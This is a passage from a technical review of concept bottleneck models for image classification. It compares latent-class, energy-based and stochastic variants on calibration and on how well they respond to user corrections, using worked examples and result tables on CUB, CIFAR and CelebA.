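Latent classes can represent some kinds of dependence well. If a bird's legs have exactly one of three colors, three latent classes can express this, whereas a Gaussian over logits can't guarantee it. Several unrelated dependencies at once are much harder to represent with latent classes.

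Suppose an image leaves ten pairs of objects uncertain, such as knife and fork or keyboard and mouse. In each pair, either both objects are present or neither is, and the pairs are independent, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely combinations. Montúfar and Morton (2012), in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?*, call a vector a strong mode if its probability exceeds the total probability of all vectors that differ from it in one entry. They prove that a mixture of $K$ products has at most $K$ strong modes. Each of the 1,024 combinations is a strong mode, so LC-CBM would need 1,024 latent classes. SCBM could approximate this distribution with large variances and ten covariances, one per pair.

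The image often reduces the number of latent classes needed. If it determines the concepts in nine of the pairs, the logits $\mu_j(x)$ can express their values, and two classes are enough for the tenth pair. The number of classes becomes very large only when many separate dependencies stay uncertain in the same image, which is more likely in a cluttered scene than in a photograph of one bird.

Park notes that a mixture with enough latent classes can represent any distribution over the concepts. *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces* (2010) gives the number of classes needed for $C$ binary variables as $2^{C-1}$, which is about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ for the 112 bird concepts.

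A restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of observed and hidden binary units, is a more compact alternative that multiplies small mixtures together. For the ten pairs it needs ten hidden units and 230 parameters, while the mixture with 1,024 classes has about 21,500. Montúfar and Morton prove that this gap can grow exponentially. However, the machine's probabilities contain a normalizing sum over all concept vectors, which is usually too large to compute.

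Probabilistic circuits, which combine sums and products in several layers, can sometimes avoid both problems. A circuit for the ten pairs multiplies ten small sums, and conditioning on an answer remains exact and takes little computation. Chen and Zhao build their circuit from a known causal graph. Each query takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their calculation is exact for the graph but not for the final combination with the image network.

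## Energy-based models of inputs, concepts and classes

An energy-based model gives every combination of values a number, called its energy, and treats combinations with lower energy as more probable. Energies are easy to combine because they can be added. For example, a designer can train one network to score how well a label fits the image and another to score how well the concepts fit the label, and add their outputs. Turning the total into probabilities is harder because it requires a sum over all possible combinations. The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) of Xu and colleagues links concepts and labels in this way. It uses approximations to avoid this sum, which probably contribute to its poor calibration and weak response to corrections.

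### From energies to probabilities

The Boltzmann distribution, which comes from physics, converts the energy $E(s)$ of a combination $s$ into a probability:

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-E(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s'} e^{-E(s')} .$$

The normalizing sum $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences in energy matter, since adding the same amount to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged.

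Suppose a model assigns energy 0 to birds whose breast and belly are both yellow or both not yellow, and energy 2 to birds with only one of them yellow.

| Yellow breast | Yellow belly | Energy | $e^{-E}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1.000 | 0.44 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 0.135 | 0.06 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 0.135 | 0.06 |
| No | No | 0 | 1.000 | 0.44 |

Each concept has a probability of 0.5. If a user confirms that the breast is yellow, only the first two rows remain possible, and the probability of a yellow belly rises to $1/(1 + 0.135)$, or 0.88. The normalizing sum cancels out of this ratio.

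Adding energies multiplies the unnormalized probabilities. For the half-hidden warbler, a network that uses only the image might give each concept a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to an extra energy of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, for each absent concept. With this added to the table, confirming the breast raises the probability of a yellow belly to 0.92. But even before anyone confirms a concept, that probability is 0.67 instead of 0.6. If 0.6 was accurate, the combined model is too confident, even though neither part is wrong. Training the parts together on their total energy would fix this, but it requires computing the normalizing sum.

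### Why training needs negative samples

The usual training loss for an energy-based model is the negative log-likelihood of the true combination:

$$-\log p(s) = E(s) + \log \sum_{s'} e^{-E(s')} .$$

The first term lowers the energy of combinations in the training data, and the second raises the energy of combinations to which the model assigns high probability. Without the second term, the network could reduce the loss without limit by lowering all energies.

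With CUB's 112 concepts and 200 species, the sum has about $10^{36}$ terms, so training has to use a small selection of wrong combinations, a method called negative sampling. The loss directly raises the energy of these samples and affects other combinations only as far as the network generalizes. A concept vector drawn uniformly at random differs from the true one in about 56 of its 112 entries, so it is easy to reject and teaches the network little about near misses, such as a warbler whose concepts are all correct except for a black belly.

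### The three energies of ECBM

ECBM's total energy for an image $x$, a concept vector $c$ and a label $y$ is

$$E(x, c, y) = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{C} E_{\text{concept}}(x, c_k) + \lambda_g\, E_{\text{global}}(c, y) .$$

The class energy measures how well the label fits the image, so the model can use the image to predict the label without going through the concepts. The concept energies separately measure how well each concept fits the image. Only the global energy links the concepts with each other and with the label.

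Each label has a learned vector, and each concept has two, one for "present" and one for "absent". The networks compute energies from these vectors and the image features. The concept vectors are the same for all images, unlike CEM's embeddings.

Xu and colleagues give each energy its own negative log-likelihood and minimize a weighted sum of the three losses. For the class energy, the normalizing sum runs over 200 species. For each concept it has two terms. The global loss is

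$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = E_{\text{global}}(c, y) + \log \sum_{c',\, y'} e^{-E_{\text{global}}(c', y')},$$

and here they use negative sampling. They also corrupt some of the global network's inputs during training, to make it more robust.

The three networks share features and vectors, but no loss applies to the sum of their energies. Each network can therefore fit its own data well while the sum gives probabilities that are too high or too low, as in the warbler example. The class and concept networks also take the same photograph as input, so adding their energies can count the same evidence twice.

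### Prediction by gradient descent

To classify an image, ECBM searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search lets each concept take any value between 0 and 1 and represents it by the corresponding mixture of its "present" and "absent" vectors. It similarly represents the label as a mixture of all species. Gradient descent adjusts the concept and label values to lower the energy while the network's parameters stay fixed, and the model then rounds the result.

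This procedure finds a low-energy combination, not the probability of each concept. In the first table, after the user confirms the breast, a yellow belly has the lowest energy. If the energy changes linearly between the two concept values, the search moves the belly value to 1, although the probability of a yellow belly is 0.88. ECBM's network isn't linear, so the search can stop between the two values, but the value it reaches isn't guaranteed to be a probability.

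The search can also get stuck in a local minimum. In the warbler example, "neither yellow" has an energy of 0.81 and "both yellow" has an energy of 0. Changing only one concept from "neither yellow" raises the energy to 2.41. Gradient descent that starts near "neither yellow" therefore stays there, even though "both yellow" is more probable.

At test time, Xu and colleagues weight the class, concept and global energies in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.01. A difference of 2 in the global energy therefore counts as 0.02 and would raise the probability of a yellow belly only from 0.5 to 0.505. The links between concepts have a strong effect only if the differences in global energy are in the hundreds.

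### Accuracy before corrections

The table shows how often each model predicted all concepts correctly and how often it predicted the correct label. The figures for the full ECBM and the other concept models are averages over five runs.

| Model | CUB: all concepts | CUB: label | CelebA: all concepts | CelebA: label | AwA2: all concepts | AwA2: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 36.4% | 75.9% | 38.1% | 24.6% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
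| ProbCBM | 36.0% | 71.8% | 47.3% | 29.9% | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| CEM | 39.6% | 79.6% | 45.7% | 33.0% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| ECBM | 71.3% | 81.2% | 47.8% | 34.3% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| ECBM, class energy only | – | 82.5% | – | 26.5% | – | 90.9% |
| ECBM, no class energy | 68.0% | 72.6% | 46.4% | 17.5% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Network without concepts | – | 82.6% | – | 29.1% | – | 92.9% |

On CUB, ECBM predicts every concept correctly for 71.3% of the photographs, against 39.6% for CEM. Its accuracy on individual concepts is only slightly higher than the CBM's, at 97.3% against 96.4%, or about three wrong concepts per photograph instead of four. But ECBM's mistakes are concentrated in the other 29% of the photographs, which average more than ten mistakes each.

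Xu and colleagues conclude that ECBM captures how concepts interact and uses correct predictions to improve others. Their sensitivity analysis supports this only in part. They reduced the weight of the global energy from 0.01 to 0.0001, which leaves the concepts almost unconnected, and ECBM still predicted all concepts correctly for 67.9% of the photographs. Increasing the weight to 0.1 or 1 gave 68.0%. The links between concepts therefore seem to contribute about three of the 35 percentage points by which ECBM outperforms the CBM.

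Most of the gain must come from something else, such as the separate concept networks, the training procedure or the vectors that the concept and global networks share during training. The hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues predicts every concept separately and came close to ECBM on this measure, though its training setup was different.

On CUB, the class energy alone predicts labels better than the full model, so adding the concepts lowers label accuracy by about one percentage point. The model without a class energy is much less accurate. On CelebA, the full model predicts labels clearly better than either part alone, and better than the network without concepts.

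The comparison with ProbCBM is uneven because, for CUB and AwA2, Xu and colleagues copied ProbCBM's results from the original work, which used a smaller image network than their own ResNet101. In *EQ-CBM*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2024) later trained all models with the same mid-sized network, ResNet34. ECBM's label accuracy on CUB was then 77.1%, against 76.3% for ProbCBM and 79.0% for CEM. Its lead over ProbCBM fell from 9.4 percentage points to 0.9, and its lead over CEM disappeared.

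Results on birds with altered backgrounds also conflict. On TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with replaced backgrounds, Xu and colleagues report a label accuracy of 58.4% for ECBM and 51.8% for the best CBM, a figure they took from Koh and colleagues. Kim, Ahn and colleagues trained the models on ordinary CUB photographs and tested them on black or random backgrounds. They found that the changes affected ECBM more than their own model, and concluded that ECBM relies on a bird's surroundings as well as on the bird.

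### Corrections as conditioning

In principle, an energy-based model can condition exactly on a user's answers. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts and $R$ the rest, then

$$p(c_R, y \mid x, c_S') = \frac{e^{-E(x,\, c_S',\, c_R,\, y)}}{\sum_{c_R',\, y'} e^{-E(x,\, c_S',\, c_R',\, y')}} .$$

The order of corrections does not affect the formula's result. But after a user corrects 10 of the 112 concepts, the sum still has $2^{102}$ terms for each species. In practice, ECBM keeps the corrected values fixed and reruns the optimization to find the lowest energy after every correction.

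Xu and colleagues corrected increasing shares of the concepts on CUB, CelebA and AwA2. ECBM had the highest accuracy throughout on both single concepts and whole concept vectors, but its label accuracy stayed below that of the CBM and CEM. They attribute this to the strict bottlenecks of the CBM and CEM, which let even a few correct concepts greatly improve the label prediction, and to CEM's training with RandInt, which prepares it for corrections. ECBM was not trained with RandInt. They add that ECBM is mainly meant to provide conditional explanations, not to raise label accuracy.

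RandInt can't explain why ECBM also falls behind the plain CBM. The point about strict bottlenecks can, but it fits CEM poorly because CEM's embeddings carry information from the image. In ECBM, correcting a concept doesn't change the class energy. Suppose the class energy favors the wrong species by 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. With the weights used for prediction, the corrected concepts can outweigh this only if the global energy favors the right species by more than 300. Giving the global energy a larger weight would make corrections more effective, but raising that weight to 1 lowered label accuracy on CUB from 81.2% to 75.6% before any correction.

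### The 2026 rerun

Park ran the official ECBM code with the same image networks as the other models in the LC-CBM experiments. The calibration error is the average gap between a concept's predicted probability and its observed frequency. For the intervention AUC, the simulated user corrected the most uncertain concept first.

| Data | Model | Label accuracy | Concept calibration error | Intervention AUC |
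|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Hard CBM | 67.3% | 2.4% | 96.0% |
| | ECBM | 69.7% | 3.1% | 86.3% |
| | LC-CBM | 72.4% | 1.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard CBM | 68.8% | 5.2% | 81.9% |
| | ECBM | 71.6% | 10.9% | 75.3% |
| | LC-CBM | 71.5% | 1.0% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard CBM | 38.0% | 4.2% | 45.2% |
| | ECBM | 37.6% | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| | LC-CBM | 40.0% | 1.5% | 51.0% |

ECBM is competitive on CUB and CIFAR-10 before corrections, but afterwards it is well behind even the hard CBM, which does not propagate corrections to other concepts. On CIFAR-100, its AUC is lower than its initial label accuracy, so correcting concepts to their true values made the label predictions worse on average.

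ECBM's calibration errors suggest that its search for the lowest energy pushes most concept probabilities close to 0 or 1, as such searches tend to do. If a model gave every concept a probability of exactly 0 or 1, its calibration error would equal its share of wrong concept predictions. For ECBM, that share is 4.7% on CUB, 14.2% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on CIFAR-100. Its calibration errors are between two thirds and four fifths of these values, compared with a half or less for the hard CBM.

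Overconfidence may also explain part of the low AUC. The simulated user picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, which works poorly if the probabilities are not a good measure of which predictions are doubtful. Correcting concepts in random order would separate this effect from that of the class energy, but Park did not include ECBM in the tests with other orders. The weights of the three energies may matter too, since the original values were chosen for other datasets and Park does not mention adjusting them for CIFAR.

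### Conditional probabilities as explanations

Xu and colleagues also use ECBM to answer questions about concepts and labels in general, without reference to a particular photograph. One of their examples asks how likely the model is to predict a black crown for a Kentucky Warbler with a black bill. They derive formulas for the probability of a concept given the label, $p(c_k \mid y)$, of one concept given another, $p(c_k \mid c_j)$, and of one concept given both the label and another concept, $p(c_k \mid c_j, y)$. All of them build on the distribution of whole concept vectors for a label:

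$$p(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{p(y)} \sum_x p(y \mid c) \left[\prod_{k=1}^{C} p(c_k \mid x)\right] p(x) .$$

The global network supplies $p(y \mid c)$, the concept networks supply the product, and the sum averages over photographs. The probability $p(c_k \mid c_j, y)$ is the sum of $p(c \mid y)$ over all vectors that contain both concept values, divided by the sum over all vectors that contain $c_j$.

The product treats the concepts as independent given the photograph. If black bills and black crowns are correlated in the result, it is mainly because they occur in the same photographs or belong to the same species. The formulas therefore don't describe how the predicted probability of a black crown in a particular photograph would change after a user confirms that the bill is black.

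The estimates are close to the frequencies in the labels. On a set of 20 concepts, the average error for the black-and-white warbler was 0.0096 for $p(c_k \mid c_j, y)$ and 0.0033 for the probability that two concepts occur together. Across all species, the average error for $p(c_k \mid c_j)$ was 0.0017. However, all photographs of a CUB species share one concept vector, so the true probabilities for a given species are all 0 or 1, and a model that recognizes the species and has learned its vector gets them right. Only the probabilities across all species can lie between 0 and 1. Testing the explanations on data where members of a class differ, such as CelebA, would be more informative.

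Xu and colleagues calculated these explanations from predictions rounded to 0 or 1, which is close to counting how often the model predicts two concepts together. They say earlier models can't provide such explanations, but the same counting works for any model that predicts concepts, and their appendix shows the corresponding maps for a CBM and a CEM. Agreement with the labels also doesn't show that the model uses these relationships to choose a species, because in ECBM the class energy can determine the species with little influence from the concepts.

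### Energy-based models without links between concepts

EQ-CBM, by Kim, Ahn and colleagues, is energy-based but doesn't capture dependence between concepts, because it has a separate energy for each one. It uses the image to sample a vector $v_k$ for concept $k$ and compares it with two stored vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The network returns two scores, $e_k^{+}$ and $e_k^{-}$, and the concept's probability is $\sigma(e_k^{+} - e_k^{-})$. The label predictor receives the stored vector that fits better. Since every image with the same concept value contributes the same vector, this works much like a hard bottleneck, and correcting a concept means swapping one stored vector for the other. Correcting one concept doesn't change the others.

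Training again needs negative samples, but these are vectors instead of concept combinations. EQ-CBM generates them with Langevin dynamics, starting from random noise and taking 20 steps toward lower energy, adding fresh noise at each step. On CUB, it reached a label accuracy of 79.3%, about two points above ECBM in the same comparison, and took 4.9 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 23.2 for ECBM. The energy contributes little to this accuracy, which fell only to 78.3% without it.

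On CelebA, EQ-CBM's reported accuracy is 56.6%, compared with 42.6% for CEM, and correcting all six concepts raised it to 100%. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, too few to distinguish the usual 256 labels, so either this version of the task has fewer labels or the label predictor receives more than the concept values.

EQ-CBM also reports an uncertainty for each concept,

$$u_k = \frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\ln(e^{e_k^{+}} + e^{e_k^{-}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_k^{+} + e_k^{-})\big) - 1} .$$

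With $p_k$ for the concept's probability, this simplifies to

$$u_k = \frac{1}{1/\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)} \, - 1},$$

which is 1 at $p_k = 0.5$ and falls toward 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. For a given sample $v_k$, the score therefore contains no information beyond the probability. In the examples that Kim, Ahn and colleagues show, it is high for shadowed or hidden parts, but the probability would identify the same parts.

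More recent energy-based work has moved from classifying images to generating them. *Energy-Based Conceptual Diffusion Model* aims to estimate how likely a generated "Nighthawk" is to have a black bill or a brown crown, and to let users correct these concepts. *CoCo-Bot* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) adds concept energies to an existing generator of face images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) revised this work two months later in *EnCoBo*.

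CoCo-Bot avoids the normalizing sum because it needs only the direction in which a continuous vector $v$ becomes more probable:

$$\nabla_v \log p(v) = -\nabla_v E(v) .$$

The term $\log Z$ does not depend on $v$, so it disappears from the gradient. A generator can follow this gradient step by step from noise to an image. The method doesn't apply directly to ECBM's global energy, because that energy has no such gradient with respect to concept vectors of zeros and ones.

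CoCo-Bot combines several concepts by adding their energies, with a weight of 1 for each requested concept and −0.001 for each negated one. Asking for "not smiling" therefore does little more than remove the term for smiling. On celebrity faces with eight concepts, the generated images matched the requested concepts in 75.7% of cases, against 74.4% for an earlier model that passed unnamed visual information to the generator as well as concepts. Image quality was practically the same.

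## Whether distributions over concepts improve calibration

In a calibrated model, about 80% of the concepts with a predicted probability of 0.8 are present, so a user who reads "yellow belly: 0.8" knows how often such a prediction is right. Most models that link concepts through a joint distribution are better calibrated than the standard CBM, but part of the gain may come from correcting overconfident scores, which a much simpler method can also do. Even a model with calibrated probabilities for single concepts can be wrong about combinations of concepts or about the label.

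### Two measures on ten predictions

Suppose a model estimates the probability that the bird in each of ten photographs has a yellow belly. It assigns 0.9 to five of the birds, four of which have yellow bellies, and 0.2 to the other five, two of which do.

The expected calibration error (ECE) puts similar predictions into groups. In each group $b$, it takes the gap between the average prediction $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $f_b$, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

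$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - f_b| = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.9 - 0.8| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.2 - 0.4| = 0.15 .$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2 = \frac{4 \times 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2}{10} = 0.225 .$$

Lower is better for both, and studies usually give them as percentages, here 15% and 22.5%.

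A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If the model had given all ten photographs a probability of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten birds have yellow bellies. But it would no longer distinguish the yellow-bellied birds from the others, and its Brier score would rise to 0.24. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) explains that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a prediction to equal the true probability given the input.

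The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to distinguish cases. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with the observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.4, removes the calibration error but lowers the Brier score only to 0.20. Chance also affects the ECE. If a model correctly gives 100 photographs a probability of 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from 0.5 by about 4 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test set.

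### Single concepts, concept vectors and labels

Suppose a bird's breast and belly are hard to see in a group of photographs. Both are yellow in half of the photographs and neither is yellow in the other half, and nothing in an image shows which half it belongs to. A model that treats the two concepts as independent gives each a probability of 0.5, and so does a model that captures that they always match. Both models therefore have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25.

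They differ in the joint negative log-likelihood. The independent model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two that never occur. The other model gives 0.5 to each of the two that do:

$$-\ln(0.5 \times 0.5) \approx 1.39 \qquad\text{against}\qquad -\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69 .$$

The difference can affect the label too. Suppose birds with both parts yellow belong to species A, birds with neither to species B, and birds with exactly one to species C. The independent model gives species C a probability of 0.5, although no bird in the group belongs to it. Its label prediction is badly calibrated even though each concept prediction is calibrated.

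Directly checking the calibration of distributions over whole concept vectors would require many test images with similar predicted distributions. This is impractical with 112 concepts, so studies report the joint negative log-likelihood. Like the Brier score, it reflects both calibration and how well the model distinguishes cases.

### Concept calibration over ten seeds

Vandenhirtz and colleagues calculated the Brier score and ECE for each concept and averaged them over all concepts. The figures below are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

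| Model | Synthetic: Brier | Synthetic: ECE | CUB: Brier | CUB: ECE | CIFAR-10: Brier | CIFAR-10: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 28.79% | 22.38% | 3.93% | 2.44% | 10.42% | 4.93% |
| CEM | 29.32% | 23.55% | 4.04% | 3.25% | 11.06% | 7.11% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 24.84% | 13.54% | 3.75% | 2.73% | 10.70% | 6.07% |
| Global SCBM | 27.73% | 20.10% | 3.87% | 2.33% | 9.95% | 2.88% |
| Amortized SCBM | 25.58% | 15.57% | 3.64% | 1.85% | 9.84% | 2.22% |

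The amortized SCBM has the lowest error on both image datasets, and on CIFAR-10 its ECE is less than half the hard CBM's. The autoregressive model is best on the synthetic data but has a higher ECE than the hard CBM on CUB and CIFAR-10. Modeling dependencies between concepts therefore doesn't guarantee calibration. One possible reason for the autoregressive model's higher ECE is that an overconfident prediction early in the chain can distort later ones.

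Each concept in the synthetic dataset is present in about half of the examples, because its logit comes from a Gaussian with mean zero. A model that always predicts 0.5 would therefore have a Brier score of 25% and an ECE near zero. Only the autoregressive model has a better Brier score, and all the models have a much higher ECE. They all predict the concepts more accurately than chance, at 61% to 62%, so their high errors must come from overconfidence. The ranking on this dataset mostly shows which models are least overconfident.

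### LC-CBM and the joint likelihood

Park repeated the comparison with LC-CBM in November 2026, averaging over ten runs, or five on CIFAR-100.

| Data | Measure | Hard CBM | Global SCBM | Amortized SCBM | LC-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Concept ECE | 22.33% | 19.67% | 15.49% | 11.78% |
| | Joint negative log-likelihood | 98.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 |
| CUB | Concept ECE | 2.42% | 2.31% | 1.79% | 1.09% |
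| | Joint negative log-likelihood | 16.6 | 13.0 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Concept ECE | 5.17% | 3.00% | 2.35% | 0.97% |
| | Joint negative log-likelihood | 49.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Concept ECE | 4.16% | 2.48% | 1.67% | 1.47% |
| | Joint negative log-likelihood | 316.8 | 244.7 | 240.1 | 224.7 |

LC-CBM has the lowest values throughout, though its lead in ECE on CIFAR-100 is small. Adding latent classes to CEM also cut its ECE from 3.13% to 0.77% on CUB and from 7.51% to 1.36% on CIFAR-10. ECBM was worse calibrated than the hard CBM on all three image datasets.

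ECE and joint likelihood do not always improve together. On CUB, the global SCBM hardly improves on the hard CBM's ECE but has a clearly better joint likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the two SCBMs have almost the same joint likelihood but different ECEs.

Predictions for individual images can also improve much less than calibration does. On CIFAR-10, LC-CBM's ECE is about four fifths lower than the hard CBM's, but its Brier score is only about a tenth lower, at 9.49% against 10.52%.

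The joint likelihoods are not quite comparable, because LC-CBM's is exact, while SCBM's is a biased sampling estimate that makes the model look worse than it is. The bias can be large when only a few draws give the true concept vector much probability. Suppose one draw in 200 gives it a probability of 0.4 and the rest give it one in a million. The correct negative log-likelihood is 6.2. With 100 draws, the number Vandenhirtz and colleagues use on CUB, about 61% of the estimates include no high-probability draw and come out at 13.8, and the average estimate is about 10.5.

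Park's comparison therefore overstates LC-CBM's lead in joint likelihood by an unknown amount. Repeating the evaluation with thousands of draws would show how much. The bias is probably larger with more concepts, and on CIFAR-100 Vandenhirtz and colleagues used only 10 draws to save memory. SCBM's concept probabilities are plain averages over draws, without a logarithm, so the bias can affect its ECE only through training.

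### Why a joint model might calibrate single concepts

A model that treats concepts as independent can still assign each concept its correct probability, and with unlimited training data, the ordinary concept loss would lead it to do so. Joint models' better calibration must therefore come from how they learn from limited data.

One plausible explanation is that memorizing the training data lowers the independent loss more than the joint loss. Suppose a training photograph could show either of two species that differ in 20 concepts. An independent model that can't distinguish the species gives each of these concepts a probability of 0.5, so its loss is $20 \ln 2$, or 13.9. A joint model can give each species' concept vector a probability of 0.5, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the network memorizes the photograph, both losses fall to zero. Memorizing therefore reduces the independent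 loss 20 times as much, and a network that has memorized its training photographs tends to be overconfident on new ones.

Other differences in training also matter. When Park reduced LC-CBM to a single latent class, which makes its concepts independent, its joint negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 was 44.0, compared with 49.4 for the hard CBM and 33.2 for LC-CBM with 200 classes. About a third of LC-CBM's improvement over the hard CBM on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't come from modeling dependence between concepts. On CIFAR-100, that share is about an eighth.

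Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern, at 85.4% for the hard CBM, 86.2% for LC-CBM with one latent class, and 86.5% with 200. Adding the auxiliary loss to the hard CBM left its concept ECE at about 5.1%, so that loss does not explain the better calibration. Park does not report concept ECE for LC-CBM with one class, so the results do not directly show how much the latent classes improve calibration.

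### Calibrated concepts and a miscalibrated label

Park also varied the weight of the concept loss in LC-CBM on CIFAR-10, keeping 200 latent classes.

| Weight of the concept loss | Concept ECE | Label ECE | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73% | 5.64% | 75.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.08% | 1.33% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 0.97% | 6.32% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 1.03% | 9.43% | 69.3% |

The setting with the best concept calibration has a label ECE of 6.32%. As the weight rises from 0.3 to 3, the label ECE increases sevenfold while the concept ECE stays at about 1%. The low label ECE at 0.3 might mark the point where label predictions change from overconfident to underconfident, but Park doesn't report the direction of the errors.

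Averaging the label predictions over concept vectors gives the correct label probability if three conditions hold. The distribution over whole concept vectors must be correct, the label predictor must give the correct probability for each vector, and the image must contain no further information about the label once the true concepts are known. Concept ECE tests only part of the first condition. The third is doubtful on CIFAR-10, where the 143 concepts annotated by CLIP don't fully determine the class.

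Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that a CBM can have well-calibrated label predictions but unreliable explanations, because the model may detect a concept from something other than the property the concept names.

### A confident prediction about a hidden belly

Calibration is measured against a particular set of labels, and CUB's labels are assigned by species, regardless of what each photograph shows. Suppose a model gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.98 in 100 photographs, and 98 of them show species with that label. The model is perfectly calibrated against those labels. But if the belly is out of view in 20 of the 98, only 78 photographs show a yellow belly. The prediction is then 20 percentage points too high for a user who reads it as a description of the photograph.

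The majority vote behind the labels has a similar effect. Suppose 60% of the photographs of a species show birds with a black crown, and the rest show females without one. The vote labels every photograph "black crown". If the crown is hidden and nothing else reveals the sex, 0.6 is the right probability for the individual bird, but it is 40 percentage points below the label frequency of 100%. A model that recognizes the species and always predicts 1 gets a perfect score. The low ECEs on CUB therefore show that a model predicts a species' typical features with appropriate confidence, not that its confidence reflects what is visible. ProbCBM's occlusion test was an attempt to measure whether confidence depends on what is visible.

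*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be for skin lesion images. It simulated nine annotators per image, who agreed with the consensus diagnosis about 75% of the time. A standard recalibration method left one network with a calibration error of 18.7%. A variant that smooths the voted labels to make them less absolute halved this to 9.3%. On a second network, the error fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The simulated disagreement depended on the diagnosis and not on the individual image, so the experiment resembles the crown example more than the hidden belly example.

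On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, calibration means agreement with CLIP. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that the labeling method of Vandenhirtz and colleagues produces very unbalanced labels on CIFAR-10, so a model can easily reach high concept accuracy without learning the concepts well. Unbalanced labels also make good calibration scores easy to reach. If a concept is present in 5% of the images, a model that always predicts 0.05 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of only 4.75%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead marked each concept as present in the half of the images with the highest CLIP scores.

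### What simple recalibration could achieve

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence in a trained model by dividing every logit by a number $T$:

$$p_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_i(x)}{T}\right).$$

With $T = 2$, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Temperature scaling is probably the most widely used recalibration method, according to *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of such methods. It chooses $T$ to minimize the log loss on held-out data. Platt scaling is slightly more flexible and replaces the logit with $\alpha\mu_i + \beta$. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that temperature scaling's single parameter is unlikely to overfit but can't correct every pattern of errors. For example, a model that is overconfident about bellies and underconfident about bills would need a separate temperature for each concept. Both scaling methods adjust the probabilities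 themselves, whereas the conformal methods bound an average loss.

Neither Vandenhirtz and colleagues nor Park compares their models with a recalibrated hard CBM, but their results let us estimate how well one would do. On the synthetic data, a very large $T$ would bring all probabilities close to 0.5 and the joint negative log-likelihood close to $100 \ln 2$, or 69.3. The best $T$ should do at least about as well. The hard CBM scores 98.5 and the amortized SCBM 65.1, so tuning $T$ alone could achieve almost 90% of SCBM's reported improvement without modelling any dependencies between concepts.

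On CUB, temperature scaling can't replace a joint distribution. It never moves a probability across 0.5, so the hard CBM would still get about 5.4 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph. In an independent model, each wrong concept adds at least $\ln 2$ to the joint negative log-likelihood, so the total would be at least 3.8, compared with 1.2 for LC-CBM. Temperature scaling could still lower the hard CBM's ECE of 2.42% a good deal, but only an experiment could show whether it would match LC-CBM's 1.09%.

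Existing studies use recalibration to investigate other questions. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* includes temperature scaling as a baseline for text models, to separate the effect of calibration from the effect of distinguishing between ambiguity and model uncertainty. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues apply Platt scaling to the concept predictions of a model that, when a concept is uncertain, passes on less of the image information its named concepts don't cover. They chose the model's settings, including whether to use Platt scaling, by measuring label accuracy on validation data as a simulated user corrected concepts. They selected Platt scaling for every task except CelebA, which suggests that recalibration can help a concept model but doesn't always.

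Vandenhirtz and colleagues measure calibration partly because their simulated user corrects the most uncertain concept first. A single temperature would not change which concept is corrected, since the same concept stays closest to 0.5 when all logits are divided by the same number. A separate temperature for each concept could change it, as could a joint model. Both comparisons measured calibration before any correction. A joint distribution matters most after a correction, when the model has to revise the remaining concepts, and good calibration beforehand does not ensure that the revised probabilities are calibrated.

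## Whether modeling dependence makes interventions more efficient

Modeling a joint distribution over concepts should save users work, because each correction also updates the predictions for related concepts. It does in simulations, most clearly on bird photographs. But corrections also become more effective if the user chooses well which concept to correct first, or if the label predictor was trained on true concept values. Neither requires modeling dependence between concepts, so a fair comparison has to hold both constant.

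### Intervention curves

Efficiency here means label accuracy gained per correction. An intervention curve plots label accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, so its slope is the efficiency at each step. The intervention AUC is the curve's average height.

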